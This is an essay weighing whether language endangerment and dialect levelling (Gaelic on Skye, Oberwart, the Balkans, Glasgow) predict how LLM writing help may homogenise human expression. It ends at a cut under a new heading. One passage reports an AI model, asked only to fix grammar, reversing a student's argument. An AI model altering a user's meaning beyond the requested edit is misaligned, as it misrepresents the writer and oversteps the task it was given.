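# Language endangerment as a precedent for AI models making human expression more alike

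## What would make language loss a precedent for AI?

A language is endangered when it is losing speakers, mainly because children no longer learn it. Around half of the world's languages are endangered. Some languages disappeared because war or disease killed their speakers. Others disappeared through language shift, in which a community moves from its own language to another, usually over a few generations. People tend to shift towards a dominant language, meaning the language of government, schooling, trade or prestige in their region. Contact between two languages does not always lead to shift. A small language can last as long as adults keep passing it to children in ordinary life, which linguists call intergenerational transmission. Neko has about 650 speakers, all in one village in Papua New Guinea, and it counts as safe because the children there still learn it.

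A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. More than a billion people now use LLMs every week, most often for help with writing, and a small number of models serve most of them. Some researchers and journalists expect this to cause expressive homogenisation, a fall in the variety of wording, style or ideas across a population, which can happen whether individual texts get better or worse. A few of them see language loss as a warning of what may follow.

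### A family on Skye and 86 essays

*Family Language Policy* (Smith-Christmas, 2015) reports an eight-year study of a family on the Isle of Skye, in Scotland. The adults did their best to speak Gaelic with the children, who went to a Gaelic immersion school but still did not often speak the language. In *Being socialised into language shift*, Smith-Christmas reports that the mother and the father's mother held firmly to Gaelic. The father, his sister and his brother occasionally joined in, but they also kept up English and so took part in the shift. Smakman and Smith-Christmas tested plurals, passives and tenses across three generations of a Gaelic-speaking family on the island and found erosion in every area tested. Gaelic expresses much of its grammar through the forms of its words, and the younger speakers had trouble with those forms. In some Chinese families in Singapore, the shift has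 gone further, and grandchildren may have no language in common with their grandparents.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and AI models revised the same 86 essays. University students wrote the essays, which argued for or against self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. An expert commented on each draft and the student revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then represented every essay as a point in a mathematical space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. The students' revisions moved the points a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them a long way in roughly one direction, whichever company had built the model, into a region where no student's essay had been. The models' versions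 were also less varied as a group.

Even light editing by AI can change a writer's meaning. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the "persistent cons". The researchers asked Anthropic's model to correct only the grammar, but in its version the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It is less clear how often meaning changes along with style. A study of more than 880,000 texts, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that writing styles grew more similar while the overall meaning stayed the same.

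Abdulhai and colleagues measured how the models changed a draft, but the students never used the models' versions. The study therefore doesn't show whether people accept such changes or start to write that way unaided. On Skye, the people themselves have changed, both in what the children choose to speak and in what the younger generations are able to say.

### Three levels of diversity

"Diversity" has at least three meanings in this debate. Between-language diversity is the number of languages in use and how much they differ. Within-language diversity is the variation in words, grammar, style and dialect among speakers and writers of one language. The third meaning is the variation in one person's own use of language, since almost everyone writes to a bank differently from how they talk to a sister.

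Individual speakers can gain expressive range while their community is losing a language. The thesis *I've lost it here dè a bh' agam* (Smith-Christmas, 2012) draws on ten hours of recorded talk at home among three generations of a family on Skye and Harris, who alternate between Gaelic and English. An adult who can do that has a wider range than someone with only one language, even though the family is undergoing a shift that may leave its descendants with only English.

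A made-up example shows the same thing for writing. Three neighbours each have to write a complaint, a condolence letter and a job application. One is blunt in every letter, one is chatty and one is ornate. Then all three start using the same AI model, which drafts a firm complaint, a warm condolence letter and a formal application for whoever asks.

| Number of distinct styles | Before | After |
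|---|---|---|
| One neighbour, across the three letters | 1 | 3 |
| All three neighbours, writing the same kind of letter | 3 | 1 |
| The whole pile of nine letters | 3 | 3 |

Each neighbour has become more versatile, but their styles can no longer be told apart. The total number of styles across all their writing hasn't changed, and neither has the number of languages on the street.

Something like this happens with real users. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser which found that AI help can expand the range of ideas an individual has while reducing the diversity of the group. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants reworked AI drafts towards their own style. The reworked drafts resembled the participants' own unaided writing more than other people's, but they resembled each other even more.

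So a claim that AI makes expression "less diverse" means little unless the level is specified. Measuring single texts can also mislead. An AI text may have a wider vocabulary than a human one, because the model has learned from the writing of millions of people, and the sameness appears only when researchers compare many texts by many people.

### Who draws the comparison

That warning about measurement comes from *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) by Eva Vanmassenhove, a Tilburg University researcher who has worked on machine translation. The paper links the two kinds of loss more directly than most writing on AI. It starts from Darwin's remark that languages and species evolve along "curiously parallel" paths, then separates selection across languages, where some survive and others disappear, from selection within a language, where some words and constructions persist and others drop out.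 The title refers to the long tail in a graph of word frequencies, where a few words, such as "the", are very common and most are rare but perfectly good. A model trained to predict the next word tends to favour the common forms, which thins the tail.

In Vanmassenhove's clearest example, the English word "president" can become *président* or *présidente* in French, but the translation systems she and her colleagues tested produced the masculine far too often. The feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared from their output entirely, though French speakers still use it. Her argument that such gaps could make French itself poorer also requires that people hand enough of their writing to these systems, and that the machine-made text feeds back into the training of later models, causing a decay that researchers call model collapse. She argues that both are under way, but admits that the long-term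 effect on human language is still developing.

She explains the two losses differently. Population movements and cultural dominance have driven languages to extinction, but speakers may also adopt a dominant language because they want to understand one another. She writes that the loss of richness within a language is "less likely to be driven by collective needs like mutual intelligibility". She attributes it mostly to pressure from language technology, though she notes in a footnote that simpler wording sometimes helps a mixed audience. If nobody gains much from this loss, it is harder to justify than language shift, which at least lets people talk to more people. But if the motives differ, the loss may also proceed differently, which would make the history of endangered languages a poor guide to it.

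Much of her paper contrasts how people and models change a language's vocabulary. Languages that thrive in human use keep adding words, and she cites an estimate from digitised books that English gains about 8,500 a year. In her view, models shrink the vocabulary instead of reshaping it. She grants that more practically minded researchers might see the same flattening as efficiency, or as standardisation, in which one form of a language is selected and spread as the correct one.

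The opinion paper *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues more broadly that LLMs standardise how people write, which views they express and how they reason. Training text over-represents dominant languages and outlooks, training favours patterns that are frequent and easy to generalise, and later tuning to human ratings narrows the output further. Many people rely on the same few models and adopt some of their phrasings, and what these people write goes into the training data for the next models. The result leans towards the norms of well-off people in English-speaking and other rich countries.

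The paper barely discusses language loss, noting only in passing that global communication technology has contributed to a reduction in linguistic variation. It compares LLMs at greater length with writing, schools, books and search engines, which spread knowledge that each person still had to absorb and adapt, whereas an LLM does the reasoning and wording for the user. The paper also accepts that diversity can make coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects. It makes a serious case for worrying about homogenisation, but offers little support for the narrower idea that endangered languages show how homogenisation will go.

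Press coverage can omit these qualifications. In *Death of diversity*, an article for the Kazakhstani outlet Kursiv, Iskakov (2026) recounts how empires consolidated human speech into a handful of languages, then declares that the threat is "no longer just consolidation, but automation". The article's discussion of AI focuses on fabricated academic text and deceptive online services aimed at researchers. Such fraud need not make writing more alike, since fraudulent papers could be as varied as honest ones. Iskakov presents both empires and chatbots as big forces that "dilute" speech but doesn't identify a mechanism they share.

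### What an analogy has to supply

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is language shift, the target is writing with AI, and the further feature is a large and lasting loss of diversity.

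Many resemblances are not enough to make an argument by analogy good. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to infer that line segments of equal length do.

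Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The source and the target must share observable properties, the features within the source must be causally related, and no one can have shown that the target lacks an essential property or cause of the source. Physicists once usefully compared heat to a flowing fluid, but a fluid is conserved as it flows, and once they discovered that heat is not, the analogy no longer met her third condition.

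Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods. Which differences count as essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Bartha instead requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to carry over. He also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

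Courts similarly extend a precedent to cases where the reason behind it applies, even if the facts look very different. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But it did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its faults, so the reason behind the first ruling did not apply.

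In rough outline, languages are lost because public life rewards the dominant language and families respond by raising their children in it. Once no child learns the old language, there is soon nobody left to teach it. For language loss to be a precedent for AI, similar causal links would have to exist among people who write with LLMs. Even then, the analogy might show only that the danger deserves investigation, not that it is likely.

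### Four tests

John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues that no general formula separates good analogies from bad ones and that each analogy has to be judged on the facts specific to it. Four sets of facts are relevant to the analogy between language loss and AI.

1. Is it the same kind of loss? Endangerment removes whole languages, while the AI studies above concern people who share a language. The comparison holds if AI also reduces the number of languages in use, or if what disappears inside a language is close enough in kind to what disappears with one. More uniform drafts alongside unchanged speech would be a much smaller matter.

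2. Do the causes and dynamics match? Each family that stops speaking Gaelic leaves the remaining speakers with fewer people to speak it to, so the shift can feed itself. Homogenisation through AI would need a similar push, in which every writer who adopts the common style makes it costlier for others to keep their own. If people sound alike only because they are using the same tool, the effect might end when they put the tool down.

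3. Did people have as little choice? Authorities have punished children for speaking an Indigenous language and taken children from their parents to stop its transmission. Other speakers shifted because schools and employers worked in the dominant language. The fair question about AI is therefore what it costs a person to refuse, since a user who is free to ignore a suggestion may have an employer who expects its speed.

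4. Is the loss as permanent? When only elderly people speak a language, it loses its last fluent speakers within decades, though some communities have begun to teach theirs again. A writing style might return with the next writer or the next model, unless a generation grows up without learning to do anything else. Sourati and colleagues list the reversibility of AI's long-term cognitive effects among the questions that nobody has yet studied over time.

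Failing the second test would weaken the precedent most, because Hesse's causal condition and Bartha's requirements both make the inference depend on how the source case works. A difference in choice alone would affect who is responsible and which remedies make sense more than it would affect whether the loss occurs.

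## How many languages have been lost, and why do speakers give one up?

People speak or sign about 7,500 languages today. Papua New Guinea has about 840 of them for a population of barely 12 million, while Europe has about a quarter as many for 745 million people, according to *The collapse of the ‘Tower of Babel’* (Criado, 2026). Six in ten people communicate in one of the ten most widely spoken languages. Roughly 700 languages are known to have died out in all of human history, more than 30% of them in the last 60 years, according to Discover's *Why Are So Many Languages Dying Out?* The real number is probably far higher, because unwritten languages usually leave no trace.

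### Counting languages that left no records

In July 2026 Damián Blasi, Marcus Hamilton, Russell Gray and Claire Bowern published a study in *Science* estimating how many languages existed at each stage of the last 12,000 years. Writing is only about 6,000 years old, and for most of that time few societies used it, so the researchers worked from population rather than written records. They divided the estimated number of people by the estimated average number of people per language.

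The researchers started with data on 171 hunter-gatherer and fishing societies whose way of life had not changed profoundly through contact with farmers or herders. Such societies typically have several hundred to a little over a thousand members, and each generally speaks one language. Other researchers estimate that 4.4 to 7 million people lived 12,000 years ago. Together, these figures suggest that people then spoke about 4,500 to 6,200 languages, though the Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) gives a wider plausible range of 3,300 to 7,800. The world before farming probably had fewer languages than it does today, but it also had less than a thousandth as many people.

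Many researchers had assumed that language diversity peaked just before farming, and that farmers then spread and replaced small groups of foragers. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 20,000 languages just before farming, two to four times the new estimate.

Farming had two opposite effects on the number of languages. It fed more people, creating more communities that could split and drift apart. After a split, the two groups need 500 to 1,000 years to develop distinct languages, according to Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago*. But farming also supported larger societies, in which more people could share a language. Researchers simulated thousands of ways the average language could have gained speakers over the past 12,000 years and combined them with separate estimates of population growth.

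The table shows how a peak can arise. The round figures in the first and last rows come from Bowern, and the middle row is made up.

| | People | Average speakers per language | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years ago | 6 million | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| At the peak (invented figures) | 180 million | 3,600 | 50,000 |
| Today | 8 billion | 1.07 million | 7,500 |

Between the first two rows, the population grows thirtyfold but the average number of speakers per language only triples, so there are ten times as many languages. After that, the population grows 44-fold, but the average number of speakers per language grows almost 300-fold, and most of the languages disappear.

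In the simulations, the number of languages peaked at 20,000 to 75,000 about 1,000 to 3,000 years ago, then fell rapidly. Even the lowest peak implies a net loss of 12,500 languages, so the 700 or so known losses would be a small fraction of all losses.

These ranges are very wide, and nobody has counted the languages of any period near the peak. The researchers found the same rise and fall under many different assumptions, but Bowern told ScienceAlert, in *A Forgotten Wave of Extinction May Have Erased Thousands of Human Languages*, that the model leaves out local factors, such as when farming reached each region or whether one population replaced another. *Humanity’s ‘golden age’ of language may have occurred 2,000 years ago* (Cottier, 2026) quotes two linguists who had no part in the study. Lyle Campbell thinks the study may be on the right track but calls it "highly speculative", since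 nobody can establish how large ancient language groups were. Johanna Nichols doubts that so many neighbouring communities had separate languages. Their speech may have formed a continuum, in which people could understand the next village and the one after that. If she is right, some of what disappeared was variety within languages, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

The main evidence that states and empires caused the decline is that it began while they were expanding. Scattered ancient records also show regional languages replacing local ones. In an interview for Science Friday's *Researchers identify a ‘golden age’ of language diversity* (2026), Blasi pointed to iron weapons, the plough and the domestication of horses, which let some groups control much more territory. Those groups may have killed their neighbours, or drawn them into adopting a new identity and language. They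 may also have pushed foragers onto poorer land, where the foragers died out or had to join other groups. The model can't distinguish between these possibilities or identify the empires responsible.

If the study is right, the decline was well under way before European colonialism destroyed languages on an enormous scale. Blasi told Cottier, "It takes much less than a colonial powerhouse to destroy linguistic diversity." The earlier decline also happened without mass schooling, printing or broadcasting.

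### How linguists grade endangerment

For living languages, linguists can find out who uses which language with whom. A widely used measure of endangerment is the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS). Lewis and Simons (2010) developed it in *Assessing endangerment* from an eight-level scale by the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman. EGIDS has 13 levels, and higher numbers mean greater danger.

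| Level | Label | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | International, national, regional, trade | People use the language well beyond the home, in government, mass media or work with outsiders |
| 4–5 | Educational, written | Public schools teach literacy in it, or part of the community writes it |
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it, and children learn it as their first language |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on |
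| 7 | Shifting | Parents can speak it with each other, but none pass it on |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents still speak it actively |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or older people speak it, and they seldom have the chance |
| 9 | Dormant | Nobody speaks it beyond a symbolic level, but a community still identifies with it |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody identifies with it any more |

A language counts as endangered from level 6b, where some parents have stopped passing it on, regardless of how many people speak it. Neko, spoken in only one village, is safe, while Domari, with over a quarter of a million speakers, is endangered because young people are not reliably learning it.

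Transmission to children is the central measure because a break in it is hard to repair. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, puts 2,162 of 7,164 living languages at levels 6b and 7, where parents still know the language and could start using it with their children. It puts another 1,008 at level 8a or beyond, where, according to its *Endangered Languages*, parents can no longer do this. Children can then learn the language only if someone finds a way to teach it outside ordinary family life.

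Parents seldom stop passing on a language without a reason. Lewis and Simons, following Fishman, describe a language as having "domains of use", meaning combinations of people, place and topic in which everyone expects to hear it. A village might use one language at home, in the fields and in the shop, and another at the clinic. If the second language takes over the fields and then the shop, parents may decide that the first is not much use to their children and stop speaking it to them.

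Estimates of how many languages are endangered vary with the catalogue and the scale used to measure endangerment. Ethnologue's two groups make up 44% of living languages. The University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018) reports a higher share, including about 600 languages that only grandparents speak, and only occasionally. Children still speak about 950 of the endangered languages, but a shrinking proportion of children learn them.

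### What goes with endangerment

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues looked for conditions that accompany language endangerment worldwide in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021). They gathered data on 6,511 spoken languages, more than 90% of the total, and tested 51 possible predictors, including speaker numbers, school policy, income, farmland, roads and climate. Their statistical model estimated how likely each language was to fall into each of seven endangerment grades based on EGIDS, with all the safe levels merged into one.

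Neighbouring languages make such a comparison difficult. Ten languages in one valley may share a government, a climate and a history of conquest, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Related languages pose a similar problem. The researchers therefore accounted for similarities due to proximity, contact and relatedness, and looked for predictors that still improved the predictions. They selected the predictors using two-thirds of the languages and tested them on the rest.

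The researchers classed about 2,400 of the languages, or 37%, as threatened or worse. Of those, 13% had no first-language speakers left. They call such languages "sleeping", the term many of their communities prefer. Their best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment, about as much as similar models explain for animal species. Five factors consistently predicted endangerment, both worldwide and within regions.

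The strongest predictor of endangerment was the number of first-language speakers. Languages with fewer speakers tend to be more endangered, though this is partly circular, since a language that has been losing speakers for decades will have few left. Languages are also more endangered where more of the neighboring languages are endangered, which suggests that some pressures affect whole regions.

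More surprisingly, languages whose territory touches or overlaps that of many others are, on average, less endangered. The researchers also found no sign that islands and mountains protect languages, as they should if meeting speakers of other languages were itself the danger. People who deal regularly with several neighbouring groups often learn the neighbours' languages and keep their own.

That finding covers contact between local languages. For nine world languages, including English, Mandarin and Spanish, the researchers separately recorded whether each was an official language of the country. So the result doesn't show that contact with a powerful language is harmless. Maitz (2011), in *On explaining language shift*, notes that shift usually occurs in communities in a subordinate or minority position that are in lasting contact with a dominant community. Shift seems to depend on how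 unequal the two communities are.

Languages are more endangered where there are more roads. Contact alone may not explain this, because navigable rivers also bring people together, and the researchers found no consistent link between endangerment and waterways. They also couldn't attribute the effect to wealth or urban growth. They suggest that roads connect remote communities to towns, trade and central government, so villagers leave to find work, outsiders move in, and a common language spreads along the route. In Papua New Guinea, a lack of roads may have limited the spread of Tok Pisin, which people from different groups use to talk to each other.

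More years of schooling are also associated with greater language endangerment, much more strongly than income or life expectancy are. Most schools teach in a national language. Bilingual schools could avoid this problem, but countries with a policy on minority-language education had no less endangerment on average. One possible reason is that such policies often have another purpose. The United States passed its Bilingual Education Act in 1968 mainly to help children move into English, using their first languages only as a bridge. China's 1984 law on regional autonomy promotes both Mandarin and regional languages, but schools apply it unevenly, and some lack materials or concentrate on Mandarin.

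### What the correlations leave out

A variable can predict language endangerment without causing it. In Europe, the strongest predictor is the difference between summer and winter temperatures. This reflects the decline of languages in the Arctic, where that difference is large, and isn't evidence that cold winters make people change language.

Roads and schools are more plausible causes, but the evidence has a similar weakness. For most countries the researchers had only a national average for schooling, so they couldn't check whether the people who spent longest at school were the ones who gave up their language. An earlier study of one remote Indigenous community in northern Australia, however, found that in every generation, people with more schooling used fewer elements of the Indigenous language.

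Another limitation is that most of the model's predictors describe conditions today, while a language may have few speakers because of a massacre or an epidemic in 1850. The model therefore can't show how much of the damage came from force and how much from the slower pressures of school and work. It also leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

### Forecasts to 2100

Bromham and colleagues also estimated, mostly from demographic data, how many languages will lose their last speakers if nothing changes. If only people over 50 speak a language, the population's age structure shows roughly when the last speaker will die. For languages that some children still learn, the researchers projected a gradual decline in transmission. They then repeated the calculation for 2060 and 2100.

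By most estimates, around four languages are lost each year. One forecast is that this rate will at least triple within 40 years, to one language a month or more, and that over 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by the end of the century. A third of those have little or no documentation.

The forecast assumes that every language now considered safe will stay safe, so it may underestimate future losses. For example, Yindjibarndi, in the Pilbara region of Australia, counts as stable, but it has only about 310 first-language speakers, and many languages around it are endangered or no longer spoken. From those conditions, the model would predict that it is already critically endangered.

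In another respect the forecast may be too gloomy, because it assumes that nobody intervenes. The model predicts that Alutiiq, in Alaska, will become more endangered, but the community has started a programme to revive it. Earlier predictions were much more pessimistic. In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss warned that 90% of languages could be extinct or close to it by 2100. The newer figure has a firmer basis, because most of the predicted loss comes from breaks in transmission that have already happened.

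### From killing to silence at home

The causes of language loss range from the killing of a language's speakers to parents' choice of which language to speak at home. Ethnic cleansing by the Islamic State group in Iraq recently put some of the Middle East's oldest and most fragile dialects under extreme pressure, according to Discover. Epidemics and forced displacement can have a similar effect even when many people survive, because a scattered population has fewer chances to use its language.

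Authorities can also stop a language from being passed on without killing its speakers. They can do this directly by taking children away from their parents. Punishing pupils for speaking their language at school works more slowly, since they may still speak it at home. But someone who was beaten as a child for speaking it may later decide not to teach it to their own children, to spare them the same treatment.

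Migration and jobs can also lead people to give up a language, even without such hostility. A family that moves to a city needs the city's language for work, and its children need it to make friends. A factory that opens near a village can create the same need for workers who stay there. People can use one language at work and another at home for years, but marriage makes this harder. A couple with different first languages has to choose a language to speak at home, and usually chooses the one they both already know.

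Prestige affects all these decisions. When the people with money and authority speak one language and the poor speak another, the second can become a sign of poverty, and its speakers may avoid it even when using it would not disadvantage them. Parents then begin speaking the dominant language to their children, often deliberately. The Conversation's *Loss of languages speaks volumes about changing times* gives the example of recent migrants to Australia who favour English at home for their children's benefit.

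Several of these causes usually operate together, and large surveys have trouble separating them. Following a single community makes it easier to see how one cause leads to another.

### Oberwart, where the farmers couldn't find wives

Oberwart is a town in eastern Austria, in a region that belonged to Hungary until 1921. In the sixteenth century, wars with the Ottoman Empire killed or drove out most of the region's Hungarian speakers. German and Croatian speakers settled in their place, but Oberwart remained Hungarian-speaking. Its people commonly learned German as well, and for generations they thought it desirable to speak both.

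By the time the anthropologist Susan Gal did fieldwork there in 1974, this was changing. *Peasant men can't get wives* (Gal, 1978) describes a town of over 5,000 people, only about a quarter of them bilingual. Most of the rest were German speakers who had arrived as Oberwart grew into a commercial centre. The bilinguals had lived off small farms, but after the Second World War most took industrial jobs, full-time or alongside farming. By 1972 only a third lived from farming alone.

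People spoke German in their paid jobs and Hungarian on the farm, and each language took on the status of the work it was used for. German came to be associated with wages and a modern life, and Hungarian with being a peasant, which young people no longer respected. Young workers would say, in Hungarian, that only old peasants spoke Hungarian. Parents boasted that their children's German had no trace of Hungarian in it, since the aim was now to pass for someone who had never known Hungarian.

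Gal asked 18 women and 14 men which language they used with 11 kinds of listener, including God, grandparents, friends, a spouse, their children, government officials and doctors. She also observed many of them in conversation, and the languages they used closely matched their answers.

The listeners can be ranked from God, to whom almost everyone spoke Hungarian, to doctors, with whom German was most common. Anyone who used German with one kind of listener nearly always used it with everyone further along the ranking. A 14-year-old girl prayed in Hungarian, mixed the two languages with her grandparents and spoke German in every other situation that applied to her. Two women of 59 and 64 used Hungarian with all 11 kinds of listener, including doctors.

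Gal could treat the differences between generations in Oberwart as a history of the shift from Hungarian to German, because older records show that people did not simply return to Hungarian as they aged. German had replaced Hungarian one situation at a time. In each situation, people first used only Hungarian, then either language, then only German. Each generation used Hungarian with fewer people than the one before, though none had abandoned it outright.

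Gal also counted everyone her informants spoke to over about a week, and noted which of those contacts lived in a household that kept pigs or cows. People with more such contacts used more Hungarian. In most cases, this predicted a person's language better than whether that person was a farmer or a worker. People's contacts shaped which language they chose, and as more of those contacts went to work in factories, people had fewer occasions to speak Hungarian.

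Young women were the exception. They used less Hungarian than anyone else, and spending their days among farming families made no difference. Gal traced this to the lives open to them. A farmer's wife milked, hoed, fed the pigs and then did the housework, often supervised by her mother-in-law. Farms bought machines for the men's work first. A worker's wife had a kitchen garden to tend, got a washing machine sooner and worked far fewer hours. Running his own farm at least offered a young man some independence, but a young woman had little reason to want a peasant's life, and speaking German was also a way of rejecting it.

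The marriage register shows what followed.

| Years | Marriages of all bilinguals that were within the bilingual community | The same for bilingual farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–40 | 71% | 87% |
| 1941–60 | 65% | 54% |
| 1961–72 | 32% | 0% |

In the last period, no farmer married a bilingual woman from the town. Because the local women had turned them down, the farmers who married found wives in nearby villages where people spoke only German and still considered a farmer a respectable match. These were the men who used Hungarian most, but their children rarely if ever learned it.

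In this account, Hungarian lost ground as a side effect of choices people made for other, sensible reasons. The women wanted easier lives, the farmers wanted wives, and the parents wanted their children to do well. A child who grew up speaking only German couldn't easily reverse the parents' decision later.

Gal chose her 32 informants to cover a wide range of ages and social circles. They were not a representative sample, so her results can show how the shift worked but not what share of the town had reached each stage. Other bilingual communities have taken a different path. *Language attitude, language choice and language substitution in a bilingual family* (Fodor, 2006) quotes a later remark by Gal that bilingualism may be temporary or permanently stable, but that more often the state's language replaces the other when both groups live within the same economic and political system. That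 fits Oberwart, where people used two languages for generations and began to drop one when wage labour replaced the farm economy.

### What to look for in the case of AI

The violent causes of language loss have no close counterpart in writing with an AI model, so any useful precedent has to come from gradual shift like that in Oberwart. Reading AI text every day is something like language contact, and contact alone doesn't make people give up their own way of speaking, so widespread use of AI models wouldn't be enough to establish the precedent.

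The most important thing to look for is a reward for sounding like an AI model or a penalty for not doing so. Schools might give higher marks to essays in its style, or employers might prefer applications written that way. Prestige could then add to the pressure, as it did for the young women of Oberwart. If people came to see their own phrasing as a sign of poor education, they might avoid it even in messages to friends.

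Gal's method would suit this question well. Researchers could ask people of different ages whether they use their own words or a model's with a bank, an employer, a colleague, a sister and a dying friend. If younger people used the model in more of these situations, and nearly everyone turned to it most readily for the bank and least readily for the dying friend, with the others in the same order between, that would look like the early part of a shift, provided that people did not return to their own words as they aged. If they kept using the model for the bank and their own words for the sister for decades, stable bilingualism would be the better comparison.

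There would also have to be a break in learning. Hungarian was set to die out in Oberwart once children stopped learning it, even though their parents still spoke it well. The equivalent for AI would be a generation that never learns to put a thought into its own words. That is harder to bring about than it may seem, because children learn to express themselves from friends, books and arguments as well as from their parents, and they do much of it by talking. The break might begin in a school where nobody writes a first draft unaided, but an adult who lets a model write office emails does not cause it.

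## What happens to variety within languages that survive?

A language can keep all its speakers and still lose variety. Its dialects may fade, or its grammar may become more like that of neighbouring languages. These changes seem closer to AI's effect than the death of a language does, since someone who lets a model write their emails in English still speaks English, and so do their children. But the changes have several causes, not all of which have a counterpart in AI.

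### Three languages with one grammar

Languages in the Balkans have grown alike while remaining separate. Greek, Albanian, Romanian and Bulgarian belong to different branches of the Indo-European family, and Turkish is from another family. Yet *The Balkan Languages* (Friedman and Joseph, 2025) describes shared features in the sounds, grammar and vocabulary of a dozen languages in the region. Linguists call such a group a sprachbund, or language league.

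Brian Joseph gives an example in To Vima's *A laboratory for studying the history of language*. Ancient Greek used endings to modify colours, as English does in "reddish". Modern Greek can also use the word for "open" to mean "light", so that light blue is "open blue". Turkish, Albanian and Macedonian do the same with their own words for "open". In 1829 the Slovenian linguist Jernej Kopitar described Albanian, Romanian and the South Slavic languages of the Balkans as "three languages with one grammar".

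Joseph traces the convergence to everyday dealings between people who knew each other's languages imperfectly. Someone who knows three-quarters of a neighbour's language fills the gaps with words from their own, and the neighbour adjusts to help. Over centuries, many such compromises became fixed. Joseph thinks Ottoman rule encouraged this, because a trader could cross the whole region with a single travel document. The empire also recognised religious communities as separate units, which helped keep their languages distinct.

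Convergence of this kind reduces how much languages differ, even if their number stays the same. In the Balkans it happened because speakers of different languages needed to understand one another, and both sides changed.

### Genes as a record of contact

The Balkans could be a special case. Graff, Ringen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect worldwide in *An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity*, using genes as a record of past contact. Populations that have mixed with others tend to be more genetically varied than small, isolated ones. They divided the world's land into hexagons about 500 kilometres across. They used genetic data on 5,737 people from 650 populations, and data on 4,257 languages covering 333 features, such as whether a language uses the same word for "finger" and "hand".

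For each feature, they estimated how varied the languages in a hexagon were with a measure called normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_J log p_J) / log J

J is the number of forms the feature can take, and each p is the probability of one form in that hexagon. H is 0 if every language has the same form and 1 if all the forms are equally common. A feature with two forms scores 1 if the languages split evenly and about 0.29 if they split 95 to 5.

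Languages were more varied in genetically isolated regions. Isolation one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between coastal Tanzania and coastal Yemen, went with an average entropy of about 0.31 instead of 0.29. That is like changing 11 of the 333 features from a 95–5 split to an even one. The effect is small, but isolation predicted variety more reliably than climate, terrain, population density or the number of languages in the hexagon did.

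The average also combines very different results for individual features. About 21% clearly varied more in isolated regions, 9% clearly varied less, and the other 70% showed no clear effect. Sounds were no more affected than grammar. Repeating the analysis with a smaller language database gave weaker evidence.

Bromham and colleagues found that languages with many neighbours tend to be less endangered. Together, these findings suggest that contact between neighbours can leave languages alive but make them slightly more alike. However, genes only reflect contact between people who had children together, not influence through books or screens, so these results provide little evidence about influence from AI text.

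### London sounds in Glasgow

Dialect levelling is the loss of regional or social differences within one language as its speakers grow more alike. *Haud yer tongue and mind yer language* (Ferguson, 2020) quotes a definition in which new features also emerge and spread over a wide area.

Linguists measure levelling in two main ways. One is dialectometry, which turns the differences between the speech of two places into a numerical distance. Huisman, Majid and van Hout (2019), in *The geographical configuration of a language area influences linguistic diversity*, used it in Japan and found that varieties differed more the further apart they were in space and time. Levelling would shrink these distances from one survey to the next. The other is to choose a sound that people pronounce in two ways and calculate how often speakers use each pronunciation, out of all the times they could have used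 either.

*Bridging the gap(s)* (Stuart-Smith, 2017) describes a well-documented case of the second kind. Some Londoners say "fink" for "think" and "bruvver" for "brother", and turn the "l" of "milk" into a vowel. These pronunciations have spread to many British cities. Linguists had noticed them occasionally in Glasgow since the 1950s. In 2003 researchers recorded 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district there, both in conversation and reading word lists aloud. By then the "th" in "think" was pronounced "f" about a third of the time, and the "l" in "milk" was pronounced as a vowel about as often. The "v" of "bruvver" was newer. In 1997 nobody had used it in conversation and it was rare in the word lists, but by 2003 it accounted for about 20% of cases in the lists.

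In these respects, Glasgow has become more like London. But Glaswegians already had their own non-standard pronunciation, "hink" for "think", which limited the spread of "f" somewhat. The "f" spread mainly at the ends of words, where the local "h" cannot occur. Glaswegians as a group therefore now have three ways to pronounce "th" instead of two. As with the three neighbours and their letters, one kind of variety grew while another shrank.

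The new sounds also acquired a local meaning in Glasgow, where they suggest a tough, streetwise young person, in contrast with "posh" middle-class speech. Many working-class Glaswegians now also pronounce "loch" like "lock" and "whine" like "wine", but Stuart-Smith attributes the loss of these distinctions to long-term changes within Scottish English rather than to influence from London.

### Gaelic for seaweed but not for cars

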